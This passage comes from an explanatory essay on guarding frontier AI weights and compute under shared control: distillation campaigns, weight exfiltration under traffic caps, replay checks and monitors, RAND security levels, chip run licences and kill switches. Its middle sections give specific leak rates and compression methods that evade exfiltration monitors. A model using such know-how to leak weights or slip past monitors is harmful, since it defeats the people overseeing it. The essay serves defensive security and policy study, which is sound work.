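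The same guarantee for a model would mean that someone who had seen its answers to prompts of their choice still could not answer a new prompt as well as the model does. No developer can promise this. A fresh random number masks the key in every Schnorr signature, but a model's answer is useful because it shows how to do a task, and another model can learn from that example. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

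A service that hides its model's token scores may still give away most of the model's skill through its answers. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried to copy the mathematical skill of a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Training on the original model's complete answers recovered 96% of what they call its private capability. Training on the scores of all possible next tokens recovered 56%, and training on the scores of only the most likely ones, which some services reveal along with the answer, recovered 12%.

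A copy can also match a model's abilities without sounding like it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared several ways of copying a model, each using 1,000 queries. One of the methods that best copied the model's abilities produced the answers that least resembled the original's, so an owner who looks for familiar wording could miss a capable copy.

### Distillation on a large scale

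OpenAI has complained about unauthorised distillation since early 2025, and the published figures have grown quickly since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

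By September, Anthropic had counted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. Most of the traffic must have come after 5 June, or Anthropic must have missed it at first.

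Some of the companies collected answers to other people's questions. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from intermediaries that had recorded their customers' conversations with Claude, and Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory's details need some care, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of them.

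It is harder to say how close the imitations came. According to the same advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general text ranking by Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found K3 significantly below the best recent models at cyber tasks. In April, CAISI, the American institute, had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in 2026 the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

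None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distillation, since the companies also have their own researchers, data and chips. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has given no figure for how closely the copies matched the original. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more doubtful. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters mainly when a model learns directly from written examples, and much less in reinforcement learning, where it learns from graded attempts. He also points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that adding a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse. Distillation probably saves a competent laboratory time and money without giving it a finished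 copy.

In MacAskill's proposal, the party most likely to distill the model is one of the founders. A member government would be a legitimate user, so it would not need false accounts, and it could collect the answers that all its ministries received. The six-of-nine rule would not prevent this, because it covers only decrypting the weights.

The training would also fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10^27 operations. Lambert mentions that Olmo 3 learned from a set of examples of 20 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training an existing model with 100 billion weights on that many tokens would take about 10^22 operations. The treaty's limit is about eighty thousand times as high.

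The founders could give each member a quota of requests and keep a shared log. Distillation has to go through the project's own servers, so they would at least have a chance of noticing it. Anthropic, for example, looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills.

### Why size helps

Size is the one property that makes weights easier to guard than a key. A server that answers questions needs to send out only text, and a page-long answer of 500 tokens is about 2 kB. A 1 TB model is as large as 500 million such answers. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at roughly what customers need, a thief who breaks into the server cannot send the weights out all at once. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 as part of stricter safeguards for its more capable models.

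The cap on outgoing data cannot be lower than the service's legitimate traffic, and a popular service sends out a lot of text. If the cap is 1,000 GB a day, a thief who could use all of it could take the model in one day.

Compressing the answers is one way to lower the cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model reword its answers more briefly, then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. If every answer shrank that much, a cap of 30 GB a day would be enough, and the theft would take 33 days.

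A more extreme method has a small Claude model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions and use the answers to improve its own, so that only ten bits have to leave the server. In tests on easier problems, the small model then solved 23–72% of those that it had failed and a larger model had solved. But much of this gain came from the extra thinking. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of such problems with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better alone.

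Thieves can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink a model 16- to 100-fold, because it is practical for a thief, unlike an ordinary user, to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. Their strongest evidence comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. After they retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as it had originally learned from, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. A model with 7 billion weights did much worse at 1.5 bits per weight, though they retrained it far less. They expect still larger models to compress better, but for these they measured only how much the weights changed.

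Compression shrinks a model less if its weights are already stored compactly. Reducing a trillion weights from 8 bits each to 1.15 bits would shrink the model from 1 TB to 144 GB, about a seventh of its original size.

### Replaying the answers

Under a traffic cap, a thief can still hide data inside answers that look normal. The owner can check for this by rerunning the same prompts on a server it trusts. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers are generated from a starting number called a seed. A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same tokens, and an altered answer should differ from the rerun.

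Honest answers sometimes differ too, because chips round their results slightly differently depending, for example, on how many requests they are handling at once. This can reverse a near tie between two tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that only about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. They calculated how much a thief could hide in that variation without the check rejecting any tokens.

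In one proposal, the service logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random sample. The replay takes less computing time than the original run because the server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass. For a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

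The 200 days are a projection from tests on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They are also a worst case for the owner, since Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief uses all the room the check leaves. But if the thief first compressed the weights to 144 GB, the 200 days would fall to 29.

Models age quickly, so a 200-day delay could matter, even if it might not seem long for a government. Open models are about four months behind the frontier, so a thief who waited more than six months could probably download something as good for free by then. This would be less reassuring to MacAskill's founders, because their members would have agreed to stop training rival models.

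False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A service that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, so checking them all would raise 25 million false alarms a day even at the lower rate, too many to investigate individually. The service could automatically regenerate a suspicious answer before sending it, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest, or combine weak evidence from many answers.

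Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried adding up the evidence. Their monitor first estimates how often honest answers contain mismatches that a near tie does not easily explain. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when such mismatches are more common than expected and falls when they are not, and it raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. They set it so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and software stay similar to those used for that estimate.

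For each model and leak rate, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested 1,000 sequences of 250 answers. The monitor caught every sequence from a thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide much better by leaking more slowly, as the table shows.

| Model | Caught at the slowest leak | Caught at the middle rate | Caught at the fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
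| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor missed nearly everything on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatches as those of the other two models. This is a little worrying because many of the largest models have this design, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

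They also tried raising the alarm at the first token that the earlier check would class as dangerous. That rule missed every sequence from the thief without the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the results for single tokens, so the simplest way to use their check failed, but this does not refute their limit on hidden data.

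The misses matter less for the weights than they appear to. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief using all 250 billion tokens a day would need almost three years to take 1 TB, or about five months to take the compressed version. Stealing the full terabyte would take about a trillion answers, so the monitor would have far more than 250 answers in which to detect the theft, provided that the leak raised the number of suspicious mismatches at all.

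### Why the limit does not protect a key

A terabyte in 200 days is about 58 kB a second. A limit set at that rate gives very different protection to other data that might leave the server.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 58 kB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | 32 bytes | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 1.1 milliseconds |
| Page-long answer | 2 kB | 35 milliseconds |
| A trillion weights, compressed | 144 GB | 29 days |
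| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 200 days |

No practical limit on outgoing traffic can stop someone from copying out a signing key. A limit low enough to delay a 32-byte key would also block the signatures the system needs to send. Even ICANN's logs of a single signing run are far larger than the root key.

Monitoring does not solve this problem either. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the slow leaks they missed could still carry small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit data key would take about 8,400 tokens to leak, or roughly 30 answers of the length they tested. On three of the four models, even the thief without the seed could have leaked a whole data key before the typical alarm, if the altered answers were as long as the honest ones.

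This matters to the founders because the enclave briefly holds the data key. If the key leaks, a thief who can reach any encrypted copy it opens can get the weights despite the server's traffic limit. The approved software should therefore erase the data key as soon as the weights are loaded, before it answers any questions. The founders could also encrypt each country's copy with a different data key, so that one leaked key would open only one country's copy.

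A server that replays answers to check them needs the weights in readable form, so the founders would have to release the key to a second machine. Putting that machine in the same data centre would give the host control of both the original and the check, while putting it in another country would give another host a copy.

The traffic limit and the replay are meant to keep out spies who work over the network, and neither would stop a host from carrying the drives or servers out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access, and Brown and colleagues assume that the thief cannot plug in a USB drive.

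### Five levels of security

The protection a model needs depends on who is trying to steal it. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant for a stronger kind of attacker than the last. It based them partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Level 3 is meant to protect against cybercrime groups and insiders. A company at Level 4 could probably withstand most standard operations by the world's leading state hackers, and a company at Level 5 could plausibly withstand most of their top-priority operations.

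MacAskill's founders would need Level 5, because the countries most likely to want their model include some of the world's most capable attackers. Rinberg and colleagues present their replay check mainly as a way to get from Level 3 to Level 4. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both studies of replay.

Companies can also reduce the number of people and programs able to copy the weights. RAND points out that most work on a model does not require free access to the whole file, and recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar aim at Google DeepMind, which wants fewer people to be able to access weights on their own. Researchers would do their normal work through an interface, which the company could then concentrate on securing.

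Level 5 was still a plan in 2026. The version of the SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June contains 43 controls and focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that more than 50 participants work with the task force, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and chip suppliers. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to, which suggests that it does not think any laboratory is there yet. Outsiders have little basis for judging which of the lower levels each company meets.

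### After one copy gets out

All these measures have to work every time, because a thief needs only one complete copy. Relying parties can stop trusting a stolen signing key, but nobody can revoke stolen weights, because a model runs without anyone else having to accept it. RAND noted that by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

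Someone who steals a copy of the weights doesn't need the quorum again. To run the model, they need only its architecture and enough computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and quotas and logs don't apply on a machine the founders don't control.

The original model still works as before after someone copies its weights. The first sign of a theft might be a rival service with suspiciously similar abilities, but distillation could also explain the similarity.

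Brown and colleagues favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. They found it cheap and reasonably robust. The founders could mark each site's copy differently to trace a stolen copy to its host. But they would need the stolen weights to check for the mark, and a government that used the model only inside its own buildings would never have to show them.

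## Making chips and data centres depend on a shared signature

A government with a stolen model still needs chips to run it. Chips are much easier to count than files, and few companies can make the best ones. Several proposals therefore build the control into the chip, which would work only while it had a run licence, which is a signed permission that expires.

This turns control of compute back into custody of a key. The chip becomes a relying party, like a resolver that checks the root zone's signatures. The custodians only have to protect the key that signs the licences, and that key never has to be in a data centre. They can keep it in an HSM, or hold shares of it in several countries, and use it in a ceremony similar to ICANN's.

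### From the factory to the last licence

The maker writes the custodians' public key into a part of the chip that nobody can change later, which makes the key awkward to replace if somebody steals the matching private key. Once a week, say, the custodians sign a message such as "licence 412, good for one week". The data centre's operator downloads it and passes it to the chip. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. If both checks pass, it starts a one-week countdown. If the countdown ends before the next licence arrives, the chip stops or drops to a fraction of its normal speed.

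The signature check is easy to implement, but the countdown is harder because the operator controls almost everything a chip could use to tell the time. A chip can count its own clock cycles, but the count stops when the power is off. An operator could therefore stockpile licences, even though computing time itself can't be stockpiled. Suppose an operator leaves 10,000 chips switched off in a warehouse for a year and saves every weekly licence. If the custodians then stop signing, the operator can use the 52 saved licences one after another to run the chips for a year.

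A new chip that left the factory with its counter at zero would be worse still, because it would accept every licence the custodians had ever issued. The maker can prevent that by setting the counter to the latest number before shipping. For chips in storage, the designers could add a small battery-powered clock to the package. Alternatively, each chip could generate a random number when it starts and require a licence containing that number, but then every chip would need its own licence.

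### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a scheme of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). He was answering critics who thought his plans for defensive technology would take too long if superintelligent AI was only a few years away. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

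Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received all three required signatures every week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

In a two-year pause that cut computing by 90%, the world would do as much computing as it normally does in 73 days. A 99% cut would leave about a week's worth. A training run that needs all of a company's chips for 90 days would take two and a half years on a tenth of them and almost 25 years on a hundredth.

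Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, any one body can stop the chips by declining to sign, and the other two cannot overrule it. This makes a pause easy to start, but the chips would also stop if any of the three accidentally missed a weekly signature. ICANN's three-of-seven rule instead lets signing go ahead when four officers are missing.

The bodies could sign separately, with each chip storing three public keys, or they could use threshold signing to make one joint signature. Separate signatures seem better because they let anyone see which body refused and take up only 128 more bytes.

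The same signatures would work on every device, so the signers could not shut down everyone else's chips while leaving an army's running. The scheme's main purpose is to prevent such exemptions. A law that orders companies to shut down can include exceptions, and more can be added later. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects any government that passes safety rules to exempt its own military.

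The three bodies could still get round this by signing a licence in secret and giving it to one army, whose chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped. Buterin's optional addition would prevent this by making chips also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep copies of. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone could then download the licence, because it would have to be public before it worked.

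The all-or-nothing design also makes it hard for members to use the scheme against each other. In MacAskill's project, the other founders could not stop the American half of the compute without stopping their own half. They would therefore think hard before refusing to sign, and the United States could be fairly confident that any refusal was not for commercial advantage.

Buterin sees other advantages. The ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. Inspectors could make random checks that the hardware was genuine. Having to go online every week for a signature would be annoying enough, he thinks, to stop governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

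He calls the pause button an incomplete stopgap, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. It would also take years to become effective. Suppose that from tomorrow every new industrial chip needed a licence, the world's total compute doubled every year, and nobody retired an existing chip. The existing chips would still make up more than a tenth of the total for over three years, so even a perfect pause before then would miss the 90% target. Reaching the 99% target would take between six and seven years.

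### Other ways to stop a cluster

A custodian could instead license each chip separately. The custodian could then cut off a single smuggler or country, or let a hospital keep its chips running through a pause. 100,000 licences of about 100 bytes each would take up only 10 MB. But the people at the ceremony would find it harder to check what they were signing. Everyone in a room can read "licence 412, all chips", but someone could add chips to a list of 100,000 serial numbers as a favour without the others noticing.

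Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further than a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign claims about its work. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. One enclosure could hold several chips, and enclosures could authenticate each other and certify a job that runs across thousands of them.

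This would give an AI chip the main protection that an HSM has and a GPU server lacks. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules about what the chip computes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions counting arithmetic operations, limiting training dataset size and checking a model's architecture. MacAskill's founders could use the operation count to enforce their treaty's limit of 10^27 operations while allowing smaller jobs, which an on-off switch cannot do. Repairs and cooling would still be difficult, as with any sealed GPU server.

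Nobody has put FlexHEG into commercial use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls it conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler measures in parallel. One is offline licensing, which permits a chip to do a limited amount of work and requires no network connection between licences. Another is a fixed set, which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others, too few to train a large model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, covers ways to build the guarantees into new chips, retrofit them to existing ones, change the firmware, or reuse the network card that carries a chip's data.

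A cluster with a remote kill switch runs until a stop order arrives, so a host that wants to keep it running only has to block the order, perhaps by unplugging a cable. Unplugging the cable would stop a cluster that needs a run licence, because it runs only while permission keeps arriving. MacAskill wants kill switches in case the United States seizes the data centres, but run licences would suit his purpose better, since a government that had seized the data centres would control the cables. If the founders signed the licences under the six-of-nine rule, any four could stop the chips by withholding their signatures.

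Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a small-scale demonstration with Mithril Security in which a model's owner could shut the model down remotely. The partners ran it on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and said it was not necessarily ready for use because of this slowness and because some hardware vulnerabilities still needed fixing.

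US lawmakers have also proposed a legal kill switch. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the department could also order the company to slow the model down, that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and that fines could reach $20 million a day. The company would carry out the order itself, so the arrangement depends on the company's obedience and on one government's judgement.

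Cutting a data centre's power needs no new technology. At up to 960 watts each, 100,000 GPUs can draw nearly 100 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size is hard to hide from its electricity supplier. A power cut also clears the weights from the GPUs' memory, though not from the drives. But the host country controls its own grid, and many data centres have generators. Other founders could cut the power to an American site only with American help or by sabotage.

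| Method | How custodians stop a cluster | Can they single out one site? | How the host might get round it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weekly licence | Decline to sign | No | Alter the chips | Proposed |
| Licence for each chip | Leave its chips off the list | Yes | Alter the chips | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | Change the rules, or let permission expire | Yes, or one kind of work | Open the enclosure undetected | Designs on paper |
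| Remote kill switch | Send a stop order | Yes | Block the order | Small demonstration; US bill |
| Power cut | Disconnect the supply | Yes | Use generators, or refuse access | Available to whoever controls the supply |

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Governments have made most progress with a more modest aim, finding out where chips are. Like a licence, a location check relies on a signature, but the chip signs and a distant server checks. The server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. TechSpot reported that Tim Fist, a former engineer, thought the method could identify the country a chip is in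 by using several servers in different places.

Dorsey (2026) noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that delay-based checks had already been demonstrated on NVIDIA's H100. Alphabet reportedly uses similar tracking to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

NVIDIA said in 2025 that it could not track its products after selling them, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. That December it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as part of a push against smuggling. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server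 data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) added that NVIDIA had given no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, since parts of the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore.

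The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced American chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House group including Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, introduced a matching bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the government bureau that enforces export controls has few resources for tracking chips through many countries and companies.

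*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version requires a "chip security mechanism" within a year of becoming law, where the original allowed 180 days. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, which could be a location signal or a periodic audit. The department then has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them within a further two. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the delays, and also to the word "periodic" because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things off the site.

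Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could of course meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Six companies that track sensitive shipments support the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and would presumably gain some business from it.

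The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

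None of this would stop a chip from running. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, though he conceded that blocking them remotely would be technically difficult. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

A law like Foster's could produce the chips that Buterin's scheme needs but give the key to a different owner. If the US government alone signed the licences, it could shut down every other founder's data centres without giving the founders any power over the United States. Buterin similarly objects that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. He would rather limit everyone equally.

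### The chip belongs to the other side

Shared custody protects the licensing key as well as it protects any signing key. But someone who wants to run a chip without permission does not need the key, because they can attack the chip's signature check.

This hardly arises with the root zone. A resolver's operator can switch off signature checking at any time, but that only exposes the operator's own users to forgeries, so relying parties and key holders both want signatures checked. The operator of a licensed cluster, however, would often be better off if the chips accepted any signature, valid or not. Custodians can choose the safe that holds an HSM, but the chips sit in a building that belongs to the operator they want to restrain, who may have months to tamper with them.

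AI chips are also far more numerous than ICANN's handful of HSMs. AI companies have built single sites with over 100,000 GPUs. A founder with such a site could take a few chips to a laboratory, learn how to disable the countdown, and put them back among the others.

How much this matters depends on how many chips the host can alter. If the check is built into the silicon, the host may have to alter each chip separately, which is slow and expensive. A firmware flaw would be far worse, because the host could switch off the check across the whole site in an afternoon, but an inspector could easily discover this by examining any chip.

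### Three hundred random checks

Inspectors visiting a site with 100,000 chips could test 300 randomly chosen ones. They might isolate a chip from the network, let its licence expire and see whether it stops working, then open the package and look for changes. If 1% of the site's chips are altered, each chip tested has a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

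| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Share | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 8 (one server) | 0.008% | 2.4% | About 31,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 95,000 |

These odds are tolerable if the goal is to limit total compute. A host that alters few enough chips to escape notice gains little computing power. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the whole site could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^27 operations in about 290 days, while 1,000 altered chips would take 79 years. Buterin's pause already lets 1–10% of the world's compute keep running, so a few hidden chips at each site would fit within that margin.

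Repeated visits improve the odds further. If inspectors draw a new sample of 300 every month, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips within a year. During a pause they could also check the electricity meter, because a site whose chips have all stopped should use very little power. A thousand GPUs running in secret would draw up to a megawatt.

The same inspections would do little to protect weights. A host that wants to copy the weights needs to break into only one server. Inspectors would have about a 2% chance of finding that server on one visit, and even if they did, the copy might already have been moved elsewhere. But if they find a chip running without the required licence, they can remove it, and the host has gained only the work the chip has already done.

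The percentages assume that every check is perfect and that the sample is random. If a check spots an altered chip only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. If the host knows the date in advance, it can put the good chips back, as Rehman fears. The inspectors also need a complete list to draw from, since they can't pick a chip that isn't on it. The March version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

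### The dispute over chip controls

In August 2025 David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, published the company's case against kill switches. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments would try to find and use, and that it would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, through which the US government tried to gain access to encrypted telephone calls in the 1990s. The chip failed partly because researchers found flaws in it. Reber did not object to features like remote wiping on a lost phone, because the owner controls those.

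Part of this argument is about secrecy, but a run licence does not need to be secret. The designers could publish the public key, the licence format and the circuit that checks licences, so that buyers could see exactly what would make a chip stop. Stealing the power to stop the chips would also be harder than Reber suggests. An attacker who stole the licensing key could only issue licences, which keep chips running. To stop the chips, the attacker would have to prevent the real licences from arriving, either at one site or at the source.

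But Reber's point about ownership still holds. A licence is meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip, and no amount of openness will make that attractive to buyers.

A few days earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

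China's suspicion is a practical problem for any pause. If Chinese companies bought domestic chips without a licence check, and those chips made up 20% of the world's compute, stopping every other chip would cut the total by only 80%. The natural response is to give China a share of the control. If China trusted one of Buterin's three bodies, it could stop the world's industrial AI chips as easily as the United States could. That arrangement would at least treat the two countries equally, though it isn't obvious that either government would accept it.

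The most serious objection is that one fault could stop everything. NVIDIA's chips are used in medical scanners, banks and air-traffic systems as well as in AI laboratories. A bug in the signing software, a budget dispute at one of the three bodies, or a badly timed cable failure could leave them all without a licence. ICANN could cope with a jammed safe because it had weeks to spare, but the chips in Buterin's proposal would have a week at most.

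Some remedies are fairly easy. The exemption for consumer hardware could cover a scanner with one small GPU. The custodians could sign several licences ahead, as ICANN did during the pandemic, and release them weekly, though somebody would have to guard the unreleased ones. The chips could also slow down instead of stopping. If every chip dropped to a tenth of its speed, the world would reach Buterin's 90% target, and a hospital that normally used less than a tenth of its capacity might hardly notice.

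A hospital that rents busy chips in a large data centre would still be harmed, and an all-or-nothing system couldn't exempt it. Licences for single chips would allow an exemption, but an army could then ask for one too. Supporters have to decide which is worse, the risk of an accident that affects everyone or the risk of a pause that exempts the most dangerous users. FlexHEG, if it can be built, might eventually make this choice easier by distinguishing a large training run from a hospital's ordinary work.

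A pause on compute would do little to stop a model that already exists. If the founders stop an American data centre after someone there has copied the weights, the copy can run on any other server with enough memory, including one with older chips that have no licence check. A worldwide pause would reach more of those servers, but even a 99% cut would leave 1,000 of every 100,000 chips running. At eight chips per server, those 1,000 chips could run 125 copies of a 1 TB model.

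## Deciding how many must agree, and to what

Whether the founders lock the weights or the chips, they have to decide how many of them must agree to unlock them. If t of n parties must agree, any n − t + 1 of them can block the rest, because their refusal leaves only t − 1 willing to sign. In MacAskill's six-of-nine scheme, any six founders can unlock the weights and any four can block the unlocking. If the threshold were eight, any two could block it.

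The lock would not match the project's own voting rule, which requires two thirds of the votes as well as six founders for major decisions such as deploying a model. MacAskill's note for Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes, so it can veto such a decision by itself. But it can't veto decryption, because that takes only six shares of the data key and the other eight founders hold eight between them. They could decrypt a model that the United States had voted not to deploy.

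The founders could close this gap by splitting the data key into two halves, giving one to the United States and dividing the other among the remaining eight so that any five can rebuild it. Opening the weights would then take the United States and five others. But MacAskill wants the split to restrain the United States, and under this version nobody could open the weights if the United States withheld or lost its half.

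### Starting, continuing and stopping

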